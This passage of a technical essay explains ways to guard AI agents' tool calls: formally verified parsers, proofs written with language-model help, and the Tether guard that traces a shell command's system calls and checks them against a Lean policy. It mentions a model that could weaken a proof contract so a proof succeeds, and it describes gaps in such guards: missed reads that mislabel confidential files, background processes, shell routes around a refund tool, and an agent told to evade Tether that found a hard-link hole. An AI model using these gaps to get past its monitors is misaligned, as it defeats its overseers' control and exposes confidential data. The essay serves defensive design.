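The boundary between programming languages is a bigger risk. A Python application that calls a verified C parser needs a binding, code that converts values between the two languages. The binding might round a large integer or drop a field after the verified parser has read it correctly, or it might not call the verified code at all. Hyperpolymath's *proven 0.9.0* (2025) describes a "formally verified library" for parsing and other tasks, but its function for parsing JSON in Rust passes the text to serde_json, an ordinary Rust library. A reviewer should trace a call from the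 application to the function named in the theorem.

A proof about the guard's parser does not cover the executor's parser. If both sides use code generated from one specification, the theorems cover both. This is possible for some tools because EverParse generates C and Rust code. If someone else maintains the tool server, the condition e(s(a)) = a remains an assumption, supported by tests.

### How far the cost of proof has fallen

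Verified software used to require far more proof than code. Iammongkol and colleagues cite the operating system kernel seL4, which has 10,000 lines of code and about 480,000 lines of proof. Language models now do much of this work. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used two versions of Anthropic's Claude to verify 37 algorithms, mostly about graphs. One of them tests how strongly a graph is connected and is known to be very difficult to verify. Many of the proofs took a few hours to a few days of interactive work.

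In their procedure, the model first writes a contract, a formal statement of what the algorithm requires and guarantees. A person reviews the contract, and software then locks it, together with every definition it uses. Without the lock, the model could make a proof succeed by weakening the contract. Further checks reject unproved assumptions. Before attempting a proof, the model tests the contract and the intermediate claims on random inputs, which takes less effort than finding out that a claim is false while trying to prove it.

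None of the 37 algorithms is a parser for a data format, and Wesselink and colleagues leave out memory management and other low-level details, which EverParse does cover. Still, a parser and serializer for the narrow refund format above should be easier than most of their algorithms, so a small team could plausibly prove one correct in days. The human share of the work has fallen less, because someone still has to decide what a missing currency means, read the contract closely enough to notice a mistake, and check the bindings and the executor. For a tool with a few fixed fields, the effort of proving the parser correct is no longer a strong reason to leave it in the trusted base.

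### Running a command before deciding on it

A shell command can call any program on the computer, so a verified parser for the shell's language would still not reveal what the command does. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a guard that handles each command in five steps:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
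2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates the record into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, copy, delete and upload.
4. A policy written in Lean allows or denies each action.
5. If the policy allows all of them, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the layer.

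Tether keeps a label for each file, so the policy can take earlier commands into account. Suppose an agent is allowed to send a status report to an outside website, but the customer list is confidential. The agent sends `report.txt`, and the policy allows it. The agent then copies the customer list into `report.txt`, and Tether labels the report confidential. When the agent runs the same send command again, the policy denies it, whereas a rule that checked only the command's text would either allow both sends or deny both.

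In this design, Bash itself expands the variables, aliases and file patterns, so the guard does not have to parse the command separately. Tether also commits the changes it observed instead of running the command again, so the files cannot end up different from what the policy checked.

Lean checks several theorems about the policy language, including that adding a permissive rule never cancels a denial and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. Sistla and colleagues also had a language model help prove seven statements about the 24-rule policy used in their tests, including that data marked secret never enters the agent's context. All these theorems concern sequences of abstract actions. The trusted base contains the code that produces those sequences, along with the operating system kernel, the tracer, the file system layer, the proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

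### Translating system calls into actions

System calls don't state why a program made them, so Tether has to interpret them. When a process writes to a file, Tether looks at which files the process has read so far:

| Files the process has read | Abstract action | Label of the written file |
|---|---|---|
| None | Write | Its old label combined with that of the agent's context |
| One | Copy | The label of the source file |
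| Several | Concatenate | The combined labels of the source files |

For copies and concatenations, the label of the destination's directory also counts. Suppose a script merges a public price list and the confidential customer list into one file. If the tracer misses the customer list, Tether reports a copy of the price list and marks the new file as public, so the policy allows the agent to send it. The Lean theorems remain true because the policy's decision was correct for the copy Tether reported. The translation acts as an adapter here, and an error in it has the same result as an adapter that drops a field.

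Other choices in the mapping could also be wrong. Tether treats renaming a file as copying it and then deleting the original, ignores certain files that every program reads at startup, and groups standard system directories into one resource. Sistla and colleagues call the whole mapping a "semantic contract" on which the guarantees depend.

They tested this mapping with a form of differential testing. A generator produces a workflow whose abstract actions are known, then carries out each step in a randomly chosen way, because Linux offers many ways to do something like copy a file. The test compares Tether's labels and decision with the expected ones. In separate trials, an agent instructed to get around the guard exposed gaps in early versions, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. After the gaps were fixed, no attempt succeeded. These results are evidence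 for the mapping, but they don't prove that it is correct.

When the record is unclear, Tether assumes that data flowed. If a script reads one file and then writes an unrelated sentence to another, Tether still reports a copy. This makes missed flows less likely but increases false alarms.

### False alarms

Sistla and colleagues replayed agent runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. Tether wrongly blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3%) on MonitoringBenchHonest and 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) on LinuxArena. It stopped all 344 harmful runs.

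Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files not requested in the task, and 7 from connections to websites not declared in it. A company might want a guard to pause for approval in these cases. The other 17 came from the method. A search through a whole directory opens every file in it, including confidential ones, and Tether cannot detect whether the agent used their contents.

The percentages apply only to runs in which every action took place in the foreground and fitted Tether's model. They may also be optimistic for a new deployment, because the researchers refined their policy on benchmark traces until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. A company would have to refine its policy in a similar way for its own agents.

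Harmful commands are presumably rare in normal use, so most alarms would be false even at these rates. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 50 false alarms for each real one.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same rules, as text, to a language-model monitor from Claude Code. It blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether on LinuxArena (1.7%) but more on MonitoringBenchHonest (14.7%). It missed 37 of the 344 harmful runs.

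### Effects that Tether cannot stage

Tether can discard a file change held in a disposable layer, but it can stop a request to a remote service only before the proxy forwards it. If a command sends a permitted request and then tries to change a protected file, the remote service has already acted by the time Tether discards the file change.

The abstract actions also contain too little detail for many remote services. An upload action specifies a file and a destination, and a send action specifies a destination. Neither has a field for an amount, so refunds of 40 and 4000 through the same payment service are the same action. The proxy could inspect the request's contents, but the guard would then need a parser that interprets them the same way the payment service does. The published version of Tether decrypts secure web traffic only for services that the researchers emulated.

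Databases pose a similar problem because the server usually runs outside the traced command and stores the data itself, so the tracer records only an exchange of messages. Tether can block the connection but cannot distinguish a harmless query from a deletion. Sistla and colleagues suggest translating queries into additional abstract actions, which would again require the guard to parse SQL as the database does.

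Background processes can outlive the command that started them. Tether pauses them until the policy decides, but it stops tracing when the original command ends, so a strict policy has to forbid background processes. Among the replayable runs outside the main test, Sistla and colleagues attribute 36.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena to background processes or databases. Another 28.2% and 22.1%, respectively, depended on the meaning of content, such as whether a change to a permitted source file was malicious, which no record of system calls can determine.

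### Choosing by type of tool

| Tool | Verified parser and serializer | Observed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund through a payment service | Suitable; the policy can limit the amount | Unsuitable; the action does not include the amount |
| Fixed database query with parameters | Suitable, if the server sends the values separately | Can only block the connection |
| Free-form database query | Needs a parser that matches the database's | Can only block the connection |
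| File operation with a path | Covers the text of the path but not symbolic links | Suitable; the trace shows which file the tool reached |
| Shell command or script on local files | Cannot determine what the programs will do | Suitable for foreground commands |

The two methods also fail differently. A verified parser rejects text that doesn't fit its format, and the agent can write the call again. If an observing guard's tracer misses a system call, nothing signals the omission, and the policy may allow an effect it should have denied. Builders should therefore prefer structured tools with a narrow format for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and reserve observation for work on local files that has no fixed form.

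Many coding agents need both a shell and structured tools, and the shell must not let the agent bypass those tools. If the agent can also reach the payment service from a command line, a refund sent that way is never checked against the rule about amounts. The observing guard should block shell commands from connecting to the payment service, so that every refund has to go through the refund tool.
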